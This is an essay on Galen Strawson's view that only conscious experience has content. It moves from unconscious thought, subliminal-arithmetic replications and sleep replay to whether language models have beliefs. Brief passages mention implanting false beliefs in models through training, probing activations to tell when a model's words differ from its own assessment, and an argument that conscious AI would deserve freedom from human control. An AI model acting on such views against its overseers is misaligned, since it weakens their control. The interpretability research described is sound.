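While Louis sleeps, his brain keeps up its blood supply, makes neurotransmitters and maintains the insulation of its nerve fibres. He would lose his beliefs if this activity stopped. If all of it counted as mental, his belief about water would be active all the time, and the weaker thesis would not exclude anything. Strawson thinks that few or none of these processes are mental, and a defender of the weaker thesis will want to agree.

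Defining "occurrent" as functionally engaged is more useful here, because Louis's belief then counts as occurrent when he reaches for the towel but not while he sleeps.

Strawson points out that we can describe the same stretch of brain activity in subatomic, electrochemical or computational terms, so a thinking process need not be something separate from the chemistry. "His brain is working out a sum" and "ions are crossing membranes" may describe the same events. The question is whether the first description can be literally true, and not just convenient, when the person isn't conscious of anything to do with the sum.

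A defender of the weaker thesis must explain where the live process gets its content. Louis's brain can use the information that water is wet only because it has kept something that carries this information. If the process is about water, it seems that the stored structure was about water too. The defender can answer with Strawson's example of a compact disc. The pattern on the disc determines which music we hear, but there is music only while the disc is playing. Similarly, a stored structure might determine what a process is about without being about anything itself.

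That position seems coherent. But a disc can also spin in a player with the speakers unplugged, and then a signal runs through the wires but there is still no music. Strawson would say that unconscious processing is like this, and we can't tell from the comparison whether he is right.

### The hypnotist, the holiday and the conversation

Strawson gives some good examples to support the weaker thesis. In one, a hypnotist tells you on Tuesday to leaf through every book in the room the following Sunday. On Sunday you strongly want to do so, and you have very likely also become convinced that you left something important in one of the books. You didn't consciously invent this conviction, yet it lets you make sense of your desire. Strawson says it is natural to think that the process that produced the conviction involved the content that you want to leaf through every book. Otherwise it is hard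 to see why the conviction fits the desire so well.

However, by Sunday the desire is conscious. You might notice it and then think of the most common reason for searching through books. The unconscious part could be quite short, though something must still have found a reason that fit this desire rather than, say, a desire to open all the windows.

Strawson states his second example in symbols, but it can be put in everyday terms. You are sure that Anna posted you a letter on Monday and that your letterbox was empty on Wednesday. You also assume that a letter posted on Monday arrives by Wednesday. These can't all be true, and you are stuck. You go on holiday and give the letter no thought. When you get back, you realize that a letter posted on Monday arrives by Wednesday only if the post is running normally, and perhaps it wasn't. It seems that you worked this out unconsciously, and that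 the process involved the propositions that had puzzled you, since it produced an answer to that puzzle.

Psychologists call an improvement after a break "incubation". An experiment can show that people who take a break solve more problems than people who work straight through, but there are several possible explanations. The people who took a break may be less tired, or may have had brief conscious thoughts about the problem and forgotten them. The break may also have weakened a mistaken assumption, so that they start again without it. This last explanation fits Strawson's example particularly well, because the solution is mainly to give up an assumption. Better evidence of unconscious thinking would be an answer that depended on several new steps, none of which the person had taken before the break.

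The third example is ordinary conversation, in which people reply sensibly and at once without consciously composing their replies. Strawson says he writes a sentence by waiting for the right words to come to him, and knows nothing of the process except its results. He also mentions people who drive safely while absorbed in a conversation. He thinks that if any unconscious processes have content, a huge number of them probably do.

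*Spatiotemporal Dynamics in Prespeech Semantic Category Decoding* reports that recordings from inside the skull can reveal what category of thing a person is about to name. But the person may already be consciously thinking of that thing. Similarly, a driver deep in conversation may be experiencing the road without attending to it or remembering it later, and Strawson thinks that experience includes a great deal we don't attend to. These cases show that we don't consciously choose each word or each turn of the wheel, but they don't show that something with content is going on unconsciously.

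### A brain without experience

Strawson answers his own examples by imagining that someone has permanently removed your capacity for experience and left almost everything else in your brain untouched. The process that would have led you to see the answer about the letter might still run to its end, but you wouldn't see anything. The same process would produce lights if we connected it to a light-show device, and music if we connected it to another device. Strawson concludes that the process in itself has no more content than the workings of a pocket calculator.

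The last part of this argument is no stronger than it was for Louis's belief, since conscious thoughts could also drive a light show. Someone who thinks history helps determine content can also say that the process is still about the letter, because your dealings with letters explain why it has the steps it has, and connecting it to a lamp doesn't change that.

The variant faces a bigger problem when experience is removed, because it implies that the process loses its content when you lose the capacity for experience, even if none of its steps changes. Strawson makes a similar point by imagining a living creature that has never had any experience but detects colours and shapes by processes as similar as possible to the ones behind our vision. The variant implies that our processes have content but the creature's don't. Strawson finds it "utterly plausible" that only experiencing beings have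 mental content, but he can't see how anyone who thinks unconscious processes have content could justify this restriction.

One could reply that what something is often depends on its surroundings. Sliding a wooden king two squares towards a rook is part of castling during a game of chess, but not when someone is dusting the board. Perhaps a brain process similarly counts as thinking about a letter only in a being that can also think about letters consciously. But the king's movement isn't castling in itself, and anyone who defends the variant this way has to concede Strawson's point, which is only that the unconscious process doesn't have its content in itself.

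Strawson can still say that your solution to the problem is yours. Unconscious processes produce many of our decisions and ideas, but in his view this doesn't make us helpless, because we are those processes. So he can accept that you solved the problem on holiday, in the sense that your brain did. He denies only that anything in your brain was about the letter while you swam.

### Reading and adding without seeing

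Psychologists have looked for unconscious thinking by showing people words or sums they can't see and checking whether the meaning affects what they do. Sklar, Levy and colleagues reported some of the most striking results in *Reading and doing arithmetic nonconsciously* (2012). They showed a phrase or a sum to one eye and rapidly changing coloured shapes to the other. People see only the shapes at first, for up to two seconds.

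In the reading experiments, participants pressed a key as soon as they saw any words. Odd sentences such as "I ironed coffee" became visible after an average of 939 milliseconds, and sensible ones such as "I made coffee" after 959. Unpleasant phrases such as "black eye" also became visible sooner, though neither "black" nor "eye" is very unpleasant alone. This suggests that the participants' brains combined the meanings of the words before the participants saw them.

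In the main arithmetic experiments, the unseen item was a sum such as "9 − 3 − 4 =". Participants then read aloud a visible number. They were slightly faster if it was the answer to the sum, by an estimated 15 milliseconds in one experiment. The effect appeared for subtraction but not for addition, although addition is easier. The team did find an effect for simpler additions with a different task. Participants made mistakes on 3.2 per cent of trials when the unseen sum had the same answer as a visible one, and on 4.4 per cent when it didn't.

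If these results were sound, they would directly support the weaker thesis, because a brain that subtracts 3 and then 4 from 9 is going through steps at the time and seems to be keeping track of numbers.

The evidence has not held up well. Sklar and colleagues tested whether each person could see the sums and left out everyone who did better than chance. David Shanks argues in *Regressive research* that selecting people this way can create an effect by itself. Some people who can see a little will score at chance through bad luck and stay in the "unaware" group, where what they saw may speed them up.

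In *A critical reexamination of doing arithmetic nonconsciously*, Moors and Hesselmann (2017) repeated the original analysis on the original data and got the same figures. But when they also allowed for differences between the target numbers, the evidence for unconscious subtraction was weak, and the data no longer supported a difference between subtraction and addition. They also looked for a pattern familiar from experiments on numbers and didn't find it. Someone who has just worked out that the answer is 2 should respond a little more slowly to 3 than to 2, and more slowly still to 5. They called the evidence for unconscious arithmetic inconclusive.

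Karpinski and colleagues (2018), in *A direct replication*, repeated the experiment with 94 people and again found unconscious subtraction, though the effect was weak. FORRT's *Reading and doing arithmetic nonconsciously*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the attempt as successful. But *Unconscious arithmetic processing*, apparently an earlier version of Karpinski's paper, reported the effect for addition and not subtraction, in a sample of the same size. This discrepancy makes the result hard to rely on.

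The evidence for unconscious reading has held up less well. Rabagliati and colleagues (2018), in *The importance of awareness for understanding language*, ran ten large studies and found no evidence that people could understand an unseen word or phrase. Unseen sentences had some influence, but it depended on features such as their length and whether the alphabet was familiar. Simulations also showed that the usual rules for discarding data can produce false positives in such experiments.

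#### Following an unseen instruction

In another experiment from 2012, François Ric and Dominique Muller flashed an instruction and then two digits, too briefly for anyone to see. Participants then saw a digit or letter and only had to say whether it was a number. After an unseen 2 and 3, they responded faster to a 5, but only if the unseen instruction had been the French word for "add" rather than "represent". To produce this result, a brain would have to unconsciously read the instruction, remember it and add the digits.

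Tal and Mudrik (2024), in *No Evidence for Unconscious Initiation and Following of Arithmetic Rules*, tried to repeat the original study, using methods that reviewers had approved before data collection. They ran two experiments with 126 people in each and three times as many trials as the original. In the first, participants rated how much they had seen after every trial. In a test afterwards, those included in the analysis picked the right pair of digits 50 per cent of the time, the rate expected from guessing. The instruction did not affect their speed. The data were about seven times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

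Tal and Mudrik had to test 269 people to get the 126 participants for this experiment, partly because many could see the stimuli. This is less worrying than it sounds, because the kind of selection Shanks describes tends to create effects rather than hide them. The second experiment left out the ratings, in case they had distracted people, and it found no effect either.

So there is currently little reason to think that people can read unseen sentences or do unseen sums. This counts less against the holiday example, because the person had consciously studied the puzzle about the letter, perhaps for hours, before going away. A brain that can't take in a sum flashed for 20 milliseconds might still keep working on a problem that was consciously studied. Carlo Reverberi's experiment, in which an unseen 3 made it easier to respond to an 8, may fit this idea, because the participants had consciously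 read the rule connecting the two numbers.

### Single words and whole sentences

The evidence is better for single words. *The interaction between language and consciousness*, a recent review by Aubinet, Gosseries and Majerus, describes experiments in which people watch a rapid stream of items and miss a word because they have just spotted something else. About 400 milliseconds later, the missed word can still produce an electrical response in the brain associated with processing meaning. In another study, an unseen "glacier" made it easier to classify "chill" as related to coldness, but an unseen "freeze" didn't help people classify "heartless".

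Results for combinations of words are mixed. In a 2014 experiment, researchers presented an unseen "not bad" or "very bad" followed by a visible word such as "murder". Participants' brain responses suggested that the unseen "not" had at least partly reversed the meaning of "bad". But a later study with short unseen sentences such as "man pushes woman" found no such response. Aubinet and colleagues conclude that people can process the meanings of single words unconsciously but apparently must be conscious to combine them into sentences.

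They find much the same limit in sleep. In one study, people's brains followed the sounds in a stream of speech as well during sleep as when awake, but followed words, phrases and sentences only when awake. Other studies suggest that the brain can process the meaning of some words even in deep sleep. The review notes that sleep and anaesthesia affect much more than consciousness, so the loss of consciousness may not be the reason something stops working in a sleeper.

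A study from 2026 suggests that the limit may not be where the review puts it. Scientific American's *The brain processes overheard words under anesthesia* describes recordings from the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, in seven people having surgery for epilepsy, some of whom heard a podcast while fully anaesthetised. Some neurons fired more for nouns and others more for verbs. The activity for "cat" was similar to that for "dog" and very different from that for "pen", and the activity also carried predictions of the next word. Predicting a word usually means taking account of the words before it, so the brain seems to have been doing more than recognising words one at a time.

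The patients remembered nothing of the podcast, but this doesn't prove that they had no experience of it, because people can forget experiences. The researchers also think it is too early to say whether the results would be the same in sleeping people.

Anaesthesia is also an awkward case for the variant. An experiencing being has to be capable of experience now, given the right stimulation, but a noise that would wake Louis won't wake a patient under anaesthetic. Strawson admits that his definition raises the question "Capable given what?" If anaesthetised patients don't count as experiencing beings, the activity in their hippocampus has no content, though the same activity would have content in someone who was asleep.

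### Replay in the sleeping brain

Researchers have also found activity in sleepers that seems to concern particular things. In *reactivation*, a pattern of brain activity from waking life recurs without the sight or sound that first caused it. In *replay*, a series of patterns recurs in the original or reverse order, often much faster than before. *Challenges in replay detection by TDLM in post-encoding resting state* (2026) notes that most evidence for replay comes from animals, and that few studies have recorded it with microelectrodes inside human brains.

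The study that bears most directly on Louis is *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*. Some neurons in the temporal lobe respond to one particular person or object. The researchers recorded from 1,415 neurons in surgical patients, who learned a story about things that some of these neurons responded to. During deep sleep afterwards, the neurons for the things in the story became active again and tended to fire together. But their firing order didn't match the order of events in the story.

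Other studies have found something similar for movements. In *Replay of Learned Neural Firing Sequences during Rest in Human Motor Cortex*, two people with implanted electrodes napped before and after a game in which they copied sequences. Their brain activity in the second rest period resembled the activity from the sequence they had practised most. Rubin, Hosman and colleagues (2022) also report replay in *Learned Motor Patterns Are Replayed in Human Motor Cortex during Sleep*. *Reactivation of Motor-Related Gamma Activity in Human NREM Sleep* found that patterns of brain activity from a finger-tapping task recurred while nine patients slept, though patients with more of this activity didn't improve more at the task.

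If Louis read a story about a dog before bed, the neurons that respond to that dog may well be active during the night. According to the weaker thesis, something in him could then be about the dog. Strawson would have to explain activity of this sort, because he said that his scanner would find nothing in the sleeping brain with the contents of Louis's beliefs.

Strawson has a reasonable explanation. We know that a neuron goes with the dog from when it fires in someone awake, much as we find out which quartet is on a disc by playing it. It doesn't follow that the neuron is about the dog while the person sleeps. The recordings also fit the weaker thesis, whose defender can reply that waking activity is only how we find out what the sleeping activity is about, just as we may learn what a word means by asking someone who speaks the language.

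Strawson could also question whether these sleepers were without experience. People woken from deep sleep sometimes say that they were dreaming, so being in deep sleep doesn't rule out experience. But *Sleep EEG oscillations and synaptic plasticity in memory consolidation* points out that replay-like activity also occurs while people rest awake, and presumably they don't have a conscious memory each time. It would be surprising if every burst of this activity in a sleeper were a brief dream.

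The findings give little reason to think that Louis's belief that water is wet is unconscious thinking with content. The studies concern things people had learned shortly before, while Louis learned about water years ago. Also, a neuron that responds to a dog may represent the dog without representing anything the dog did. If the neurons for a dog and a postman fire together in no particular order, we can't tell from that whether the dog bit the postman or the postman bit the dog. So the activity might have content in the way a name does, but a belief needs the kind of content that a whole sentence has.

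### What each side would accept as proof

Most theories of content require more than sensitivity to meaning. The brain could respond to "chill" more easily after "glacier" just because the two words often occur together. Philosophers such as Shea and Millikan would ask whether the process has a function and whether it can perform that function wrongly.

Replay could pass this test. One theory is that it strengthens memories. Experimenters can try to influence it by playing a sound while people learn something and playing it again while they sleep. *Targeted memory reactivation elicits temporally compressed reactivation linked to spindles* says that several studies have found better memory after such cues. Suppose that a burst of activity in Louis's sleep linked the dog in the story with the wrong person, and he woke up misremembering who owned it. It would be natural to say that the activity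 had got something wrong. But researchers would have to show that the replay caused the error, and the study of finger-tapping found no link between reactivation and performance.

Strawson would not accept even this as proof. He says it is hard to see how anyone could argue people out of the view that content must be conscious. He could agree with every finding about what the neurons do and still deny that they have content in the way a conscious thought does. This isn't necessarily a fault, since he doesn't claim to predict the results of experiments.

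The failed replications don't support him either. If people can't add an unseen 2 and 3, the brain may not represent the digits at all, or it may represent each one but not be able to combine them. Tal and Mudrik think their results fit theories on which consciousness contributes to human thinking by bringing together information from different parts of the brain. But Strawson thinks unconscious processes can have the same effects, so he had no reason to expect people to fail at unconscious sums.

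Experiments threaten the weaker thesis more, because it is interesting only if some unconscious processes seem to need content. Some probably do, since the brain seems to respond to the meanings of single words without consciousness. But the examples that made the thesis attractive involve whole thoughts, such as the thought that the letter would have come by Wednesday if the post had been running. The best evidence so far for anything of that kind comes from the few anaesthetised patients who heard a podcast, and it shows only that their neurons were predicting the next word.

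## What follows for machines that have no experience, or nothing going on?

Engineers train language models, the programs behind chatbots, to predict the next word, and the models write by doing this over and over. If Strawson is right and such a program has no experience, nothing in it is intrinsically about anything, however sensibly it talks. But some of Strawson's opponents would treat a model that is running very differently from one that is just stored on a disk.

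### Sorting circles from squares

In *Mental Reality*, Strawson starts with a simple shape-sorting machine that has no electronics. It has a round hole and a square hole, sized so that circular pieces fall only through the round one and square pieces only through the square one. Another machine uses clockwork to move the pieces into position, and a third uses electronic sensors. The range ends with a living creature that sorts shapes at a distance by the light they reflect, but has no experience of any kind.

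People can sort circles from squares too, and we tend to call this a mental ability in people but not in a box with two holes. Strawson thinks the fact that we have experience and the box doesn't can't fully explain this difference. A creature might have experience, because it hears sounds, but sort shapes just as the box does, by letting them drop through holes. Its sorting would then have nothing to do with its mind.

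Other cases, such as blindsight, are harder to classify. People with blindsight, which is caused by brain damage, can respond to things they have no visual experience of. Suppose someone loses normal vision but can still sort circles from squares by blindsight. Did the ability stop being mental when the visual experience stopped, or was it never really based on experience? Strawson thinks there is "no single right answer" because of how we use the word "mental", not because we are missing some fact.

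Machines also seem to play chess and do sums. Strawson considers five responses:

1. These abilities are mental in us, so they are mental in machines too.
2. They are mental in machines, and anything with a mental ability is a mental being, so these machines are mental beings.
3. Machines without experience obviously aren't mental beings, so they have no mental abilities. Since we share these abilities with them, the abilities aren't mental in us either.
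4. We share the abilities with machines, but they are mental abilities only in us.
5. We don't really share them. Playing chess involves having certain experiences, or being disposed to have them, as well as making the moves.

Strawson's definition of a mental being, which requires experience, rules out the first two responses. He rejects the third because he finds it hard to accept that the ability to do a sum isn't mental even in people. He treats the last two as versions of the only position left. He thinks it is harmless, though it sounds odd, to say that the same ability is mental in a person but not in a machine. People can agree about what the machine does and whether it has experience, and disagree only about whether to call its ability mental.

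Strawson supports the fifth response by describing two machines that ask and answer personal questions, one "kind" and one "heartless". However gentle the first machine's replies are, most of us would say it isn't really kind, because there is nobody there to care about us. He suggests the same is true of chess, though less obviously.

But chess seems different from kindness. Being kind includes caring about someone, whereas a game of chess is a series of moves that follow the rules, and a person who loses to a computer has really lost. Belief could be like either one. Strawson says we have a powerful intuition that only an experiencing being can believe anything, which makes belief like kindness. Someone who thinks believing mainly consists of acting and reasoning in certain ways will probably think it is more like chess.

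### What makes something a mental being

Strawson defines a mental being as an experiencing being, one that is capable of experience now even if it is having none, and he thinks only mental beings can have mental properties. So Louis qualifies while he is asleep, but a machine that would become conscious if engineers added a part doesn't until they add it.

The definition is meant to draw a sharp line, though nobody knows where it falls among viruses, amoebas, grubs and insects. Strawson compares experience to light. An object that emits any photons is a source of light, and any experience, however faint, is an experience. In *AI and Consciousness*, however, Schwitzgebel (2026) lists this sharpness among ten possibly essential features of consciousness and argues that we don't know which of them are essential.

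On Strawson's definition, a mental property needn't itself involve experience. Louis's belief that wine is wet can count as mental because Louis is the right kind of being. Later in the chapter, Strawson defends a narrower view, on which no belief is strictly a mental phenomenon. Neither view allows a machine without experience to have mental properties, and his reason for saying that nothing in the sleeping Louis has content also applies to such a machine.

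### Fodor's robot

In the 2002 draft, Strawson argues that unconscious processes in people have no content, because if they did, robots and calculators would have it too. The draft also quotes an email in which Jerry Fodor argues in the opposite direction. Fodor says that most of his thoughts aren't conscious, and that his thought that it's raining is still "the thought that it's raining, whether or not I'm aware of having it". He therefore sees no reason why a robot's thought couldn't also have this content without consciousness.

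Both of them accept that people's unconscious processes and robots' processes either both have content or both lack it, so logic alone can't settle which of them is right. The choice between them depends on whether we are more confident that people's unconscious thoughts have content or that a calculator's states don't.

Fodor says that his thoughts aren't usually conscious "or, anyhow, consciously noticed", and this qualification weakens his case. Someone can have an experience without noticing it, as when a clock is ticking in the background. If Fodor's thought about the rain was like that, it was part of his experience, and it gives no reason to think a robot without experience could have the same thought. He needs examples of thoughts that are not experienced at all. Strawson's example of the holiday-maker may be one, but there could be other explanations of how the solution came to mind.

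We could also reject what they agree on. Searle can say that a person's unconscious thought has content because it could become conscious, and that the robot's state has none because it couldn't. Nicholas Shea can say that content depends partly on a system's history. Strawson imagines a computer that is accidentally programmed by a burst of radiation from space and then follows the rules of logic as well as any of us. On Shea's theory, its states would have no content at first, however similar they were to a logician's. But the states of robots with a suitable history would have content, so Shea agrees with Fodor about some machines.

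### A stored program and a running one

A machine without experience may still have a great deal going on in it. When a language model answers a question, a computer turns the words into numbers and combines them with billions of other numbers, called weights, which were fixed during training. The computer uses the temporary results, called activations, to choose the next word, then repeats the process. When nobody is using the model, its weights can sit in a file on a disk with no calculation going on. The atoms in the disk are still moving, as they are in any solid object.

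In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) says that if a neural network has attitudes, its activations would encode the occurrent ones and its weights would encode the dispositional ones. His example of a dispositional attitude is his own belief that Paris is the capital of France, which he still has when he is asleep.

A file of weights may resemble the sleeping Louis, but it is more like Strawson's compact disc without a player. Louis only has to be woken, by a noise for example, because he already has everything else he needs to think about Paris, whereas the file needs a computer to turn its numbers into an answer. A computer that has loaded the model and is waiting for a question is a closer match for Louis.

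The table compares what the main positions imply about three cases, on the assumption that the model can't have experience. It leaves out the derived content that any text has for its writers and readers. Each entry shows whether the thing believes that Paris is in France, then whether anything in it is about Paris.

| Position | Model as a file on a disk | Model answering a question about Paris | Louis in dreamless sleep |
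|---|---|---|---|
| Only experience has content (Strawson) | No belief; nothing about Paris | No belief; nothing about Paris | Belief; nothing about Paris |
| Every disposition is directed at its manifestation (Place) | Belief left open; directed at outputs, if at anything | Belief left open; directed at outputs | Belief; directed at his own future thoughts and actions |
| A belief takes its content from the conscious thoughts it would produce (Searle, Bourget) | No belief; nothing about Paris | No belief; nothing about Paris | Belief; derived content about Paris |
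| A belief is a broad profile of dispositions (Schwitzgebel) | Borderline belief at most; content left open | Borderline belief at most; content left open | Belief; content left open |
| A belief is a stored representation (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum) | Probably no belief, as nothing is using the file; possibly something about Paris | Possibly a belief; possibly something about Paris | Belief; something about Paris |
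| Content must be live | Belief left open; nothing about Paris | Belief left open; possibly something about Paris | Belief left open; nothing about Paris |
| Content must be live and in an experiencing being | Belief left open; nothing about Paris | Belief left open; nothing about Paris | Belief left open; nothing about Paris |
| There are no standing beliefs | No belief; content left open | Belief only if its current states are judgements; content left open | No belief; content left open |

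The view that only currently active states have content gives the oddest result. A chatbot answering a geography question may have a state about Paris, while a sleeping Parisian has none. Defenders of the view can accept this, since the Parisian could easily think about Paris on waking. But it shows that the view has little to do with what we normally mean by having a mind.

#### Nothing to derive content from

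Strawson and the defenders of derived content disagree about Louis, but they agree that a language model that can never become conscious has no conscious thoughts of its own from which its states could take their content. It can make someone else think consciously that Paris is in France by displaying the sentence on a screen, but a pill could also cause that thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related argument from Bourget, who thinks that the low-level systems behind our unconscious processing don't seem to be about anything if we imagine taking them out of the organisms they belong to. This argument seems to apply to a language model too, since it was never part of an organism.

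The encyclopedia's usual version of the phenomenal intentionality theory covers only actual intentional states. It allows that there could have been states whose content had nothing to do with consciousness. But language models are actual, so the theory would be false if one of them had content that didn't depend on anyone's consciousness.

The theory does allow a model to have content that comes from other people's consciousness. Kriegel's ideal interpreter, for example, might ascribe a belief about Paris to a model that could never be conscious. A model's weights also depend on what millions of people wrote when they were thinking about Paris and other things. In the 2002 draft, Strawson imagines a page that looks just like a description of Mount Fuji but came into existence by cosmic accident, and says that it isn't about Mount Fuji. A language model's output isn't accidental in that way,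 because if people had written that Paris was in Spain, the output would probably have matched what they wrote.

But this may not be the right kind of connection. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meanings only if they come from certain kinds of intentions, which language models can't plausibly have. One reply is that a model defers to human speakers, like the child who talks about a barrister without quite knowing what one is. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject this reply because the child at least means to use the word as adults do, and it isn't clear that a model means to do anything. Even if they are right, readers can give meaning to what the model prints, just as they could use the accidental page to find Mount Fuji.

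### Attributing beliefs without attributing minds

Researchers who want to predict what a model will do may not care which row of the table is correct. They can avoid the question by talking about what Chalmers calls "generalized propositional attitudes", which a system can have without having a mind. A thermostat may not believe anything, but it plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. Chalmers also thinks that the word "belief" has several meanings and that some disputes about which systems have beliefs are partly verbal.

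His long-term aim is a "thought log", a record of a system's attitudes as they change. A chess program's log might record that it has the goal of winning and gives a certain queen move an 80 per cent chance of winning. The log couldn't list every dispositional attitude, because there may be infinitely many. If a system believes that Paris is in France, it arguably also believes that Paris is in France or snow is green, and so on. One solution is to log only the attitudes that are active at the time.

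A log of beliefs also needs a subject to attribute them to, and the file of weights may not be the best candidate. In the abstract for his seminar *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, published by the Simons Foundation, Chalmers says that we talk to "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs", terms that leave open whether a model really believes anything. He thinks the quasi-agent is a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than the abstract model or the hardware. The same file could therefore support thousands of quasi-agents whose quasi-beliefs differ because people have told them different things.

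This raises the question about Louis again. Between two messages, a conversation may be only saved text that no computer is processing. If the quasi-agent still has its quasi-beliefs then, it has them while nothing is going on. Chalmers can easily accept this, because a quasi-belief doesn't have to be a state with content in Strawson's sense.

Other philosophers go further and think that some machines really have beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers language agents, which use a language model to decide what to do. It concludes that they have beliefs and desires on every viable version of two kinds of theory: those that define belief by a narrow range of dispositions, and those on which to have a belief is to be interpretable as having it. Daniel Dennett's theory is of the second kind, and it avoids implying that a thermometer has beliefs by requiring that talk of beliefs explain a thing's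 behaviour better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would.

Schwitzgebel's account is stricter, because the profile of someone who believes that Paris is in France includes experiences, such as surprise at seeing Paris on a map of Spain. According to *AI Wellbeing*, a system without experience can't clearly be a believer on this account, but it can be a borderline case, a bit like Joe with his fridge full of Budweiser, if its other dispositions are right.

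### Looking for beliefs in activations

Researchers can look inside a language model much more easily than inside Louis, because they can record and change any of its activations. Chalmers discusses an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues involving a belief much like the one in the table. They gave a model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it continued with "Paris". They then scrambled the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer produced "Paris". Finally, they put the original activations back in one place at a time to see which ones restored the answer. Some activations near the middle of the network were especially important.

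The researchers could also edit that part of the network so that the model's output placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model then generated advice to fly to Rome for people who wanted to see the tower. This is some evidence of a single stored item with several effects, as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would expect of a belief. But the model didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Someone who believed that the tower was in Rome would presumably make the connection in both directions, so the edit may have changed something closer to a habit with words than to a belief.

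Another method uses a probe, a small program that researchers train to read information from activations. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained probes to identify from its activations which squares held black or white pieces. The probes succeeded, but the network might not have been using that information. To test this, the researchers altered the activations so that the probe classified a black piece as white. The network's moves then suited the altered board.

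This is better evidence than the probe alone, because it shows that the pattern guides the network's play. If training gave the pattern the function of tracking the board, a philosopher like Shea could say that it represents the piece, and misrepresents it after the alteration. Strawson would compare the network to his program for modelling Panama's economy, since the same numbers might be useful for something unrelated to Othello. But the network learned to use those numbers by playing Othello, and his opponents think that this history determines what the numbers represent.

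Researchers have also looked for a more general sign of belief. According to *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that roughly one direction in a language model's activation space separates true statements from false ones. Shifting the model's activations in that direction can make it more truthful. Slocum and colleagues later found that training can implant a false belief that behaves much like ordinary knowledge, but the belief is fragile if it contradicts basic facts about the world.

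It would be useful to find a direction in a model's activations that separates statements it treats as true from those it treats as false. A model playing a medieval doctor, for example, may have to say things that it treats as false elsewhere. If its activations mark them as false while it says them, this is evidence that its words differ from its own assessment. But it isn't evidence that the assessment is conscious, or that the activations have content in themselves, because the researchers found the direction using statements they already understood.

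Chalmers also points out that researchers usually need to know which propositions are true before they can train a probe. That is easy for an Othello board but much harder for most of what a person or a model might believe.

### One number and sixteen answers

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) measures belief from a model's answers rather than its activations. It tests whether a single number representing a degree of belief can predict how a model will respond to many different questions about the same case.

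They used 500 cases in each of three areas. In one, the model read a patient's details and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In another, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly the werewolf. In the third, it predicted the results of social science experiments. It gave 16 outputs for each case, including probabilities, ratings and practical decisions.

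The researchers presented some of the decisions in different but equivalent forms. They might tell the model to act if the probability was above 33 per cent, tell it that missing a true case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offer it a bet at 2:1. Anyone who believed the probability was 60 per cent and wanted to follow the instructions should act in all three situations.

The researchers then estimated the degree of belief from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put two cases in the right order between 80 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and accounted for about 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Adding a second hidden number didn't noticeably improve the predictions, which suggests that one was enough.

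Being predictable from one number doesn't by itself make something a believer. If we connected a barometer to sixteen dials, the air pressure would predict every dial, and few people would say that the barometer believed anything. Unlike a barometer, the best models adjusted their decisions when someone explained that one kind of mistake was worse than another. Smolin and Wilder could also predict these models' responses quite well when a type of decision, or a whole subject area, was new to the method. This is closer to how a belief combines with whatever a person wants.

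If having a belief just means that attributing it predicts a system's behavior well enough, the study is good evidence that these models have beliefs. On Schwitzgebel's account, it shows that they have part of the dispositional profile for belief. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would want to know what in the network produces the pattern, which the study doesn't identify. Strawson and Searle could accept all its results without accepting that anything in the models is about kidneys or werewolves. Smolin and Wilder set aside whether belief consists in successful prediction.

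We also learn little about stored beliefs from the study. The model had presumably never encountered these patients before, so it formed its opinion of them when it read their details, just as Louis has to work out that 7,801 is greater than 56. When the researchers let a model reason at length first, its degree of belief changed as it reasoned. So the opinion can belong to a particular run of the model and need not already be stored in the file.

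Goldstein and Levinstein also ask whether language models have beliefs and desires. They find the evidence about the models' dispositions to act inconclusive, and much of their discussion is about internal representations. The two kinds of evidence support each other. If the number that predicts a model's decisions were also found in its activations, and changing it there changed the decisions, it would be much harder to dismiss the belief as a convenient summary. Strawson could still deny that the belief had any content.

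### Might machines have experience after all?

All this assumes that the machines have no experience. Strawson thought this was true of every machine that existed in 1994, but he also wrote that it would be "foolish" to claim that no artificial machine could ever have experience. His argument applies to anything without experience, whatever it is made of.

Experts disagree about how soon a machine might be conscious. Schwitzgebel reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton thinks AI systems are conscious already, while the neuroscientist Anil Seth and the philosopher Ned Block think machine consciousness is far off, if it is possible at all. In 2023 Chalmers put the chance of conscious AI within ten years at about 25 per cent. In a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, 25 per cent expected it within ten years and 70 per cent by 2100. Schwitzgebel himself thinks that nobody knows, and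 that we will have built thousands or millions of machines whose consciousness is disputed before anyone finds out.

If a model were conscious while answering a question about Paris, Strawson could allow that it was really thinking about Paris. Searle and Bourget could add that it kept a belief about Paris, with derived content, while it waited for the next question. The model's file on disk wouldn't count as a mental being on Strawson's definition, because it doesn't have the equipment for experience until someone loads it into a computer.

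However, consciousness alone might not be enough for a machine to mean something by its words. Krzanowski, in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, imagines someone copying hieroglyphs consciously and on purpose without meaning anything by them. Similarly, a language model might be conscious and still not mean anything by "Paris". Strawson can agree, because a conscious model might never take anything to be Paris. It might experience something else, or only a kind of hum, while it printed the right words.

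Strawson calls the line between beings with experience and everything else "of supreme moral importance". Schwitzgebel says that if AI systems come to have rich and meaningful conscious lives, they will deserve rights, including a right to develop free from our control. If they only seem to have such lives, he says, people may sacrifice human interests for things that have no interests. *AI Wellbeing* adds that if desire depends on feelings such as pleasure, as some philosophers think, then a system that can't be conscious can't want anything, even if it has beliefs.
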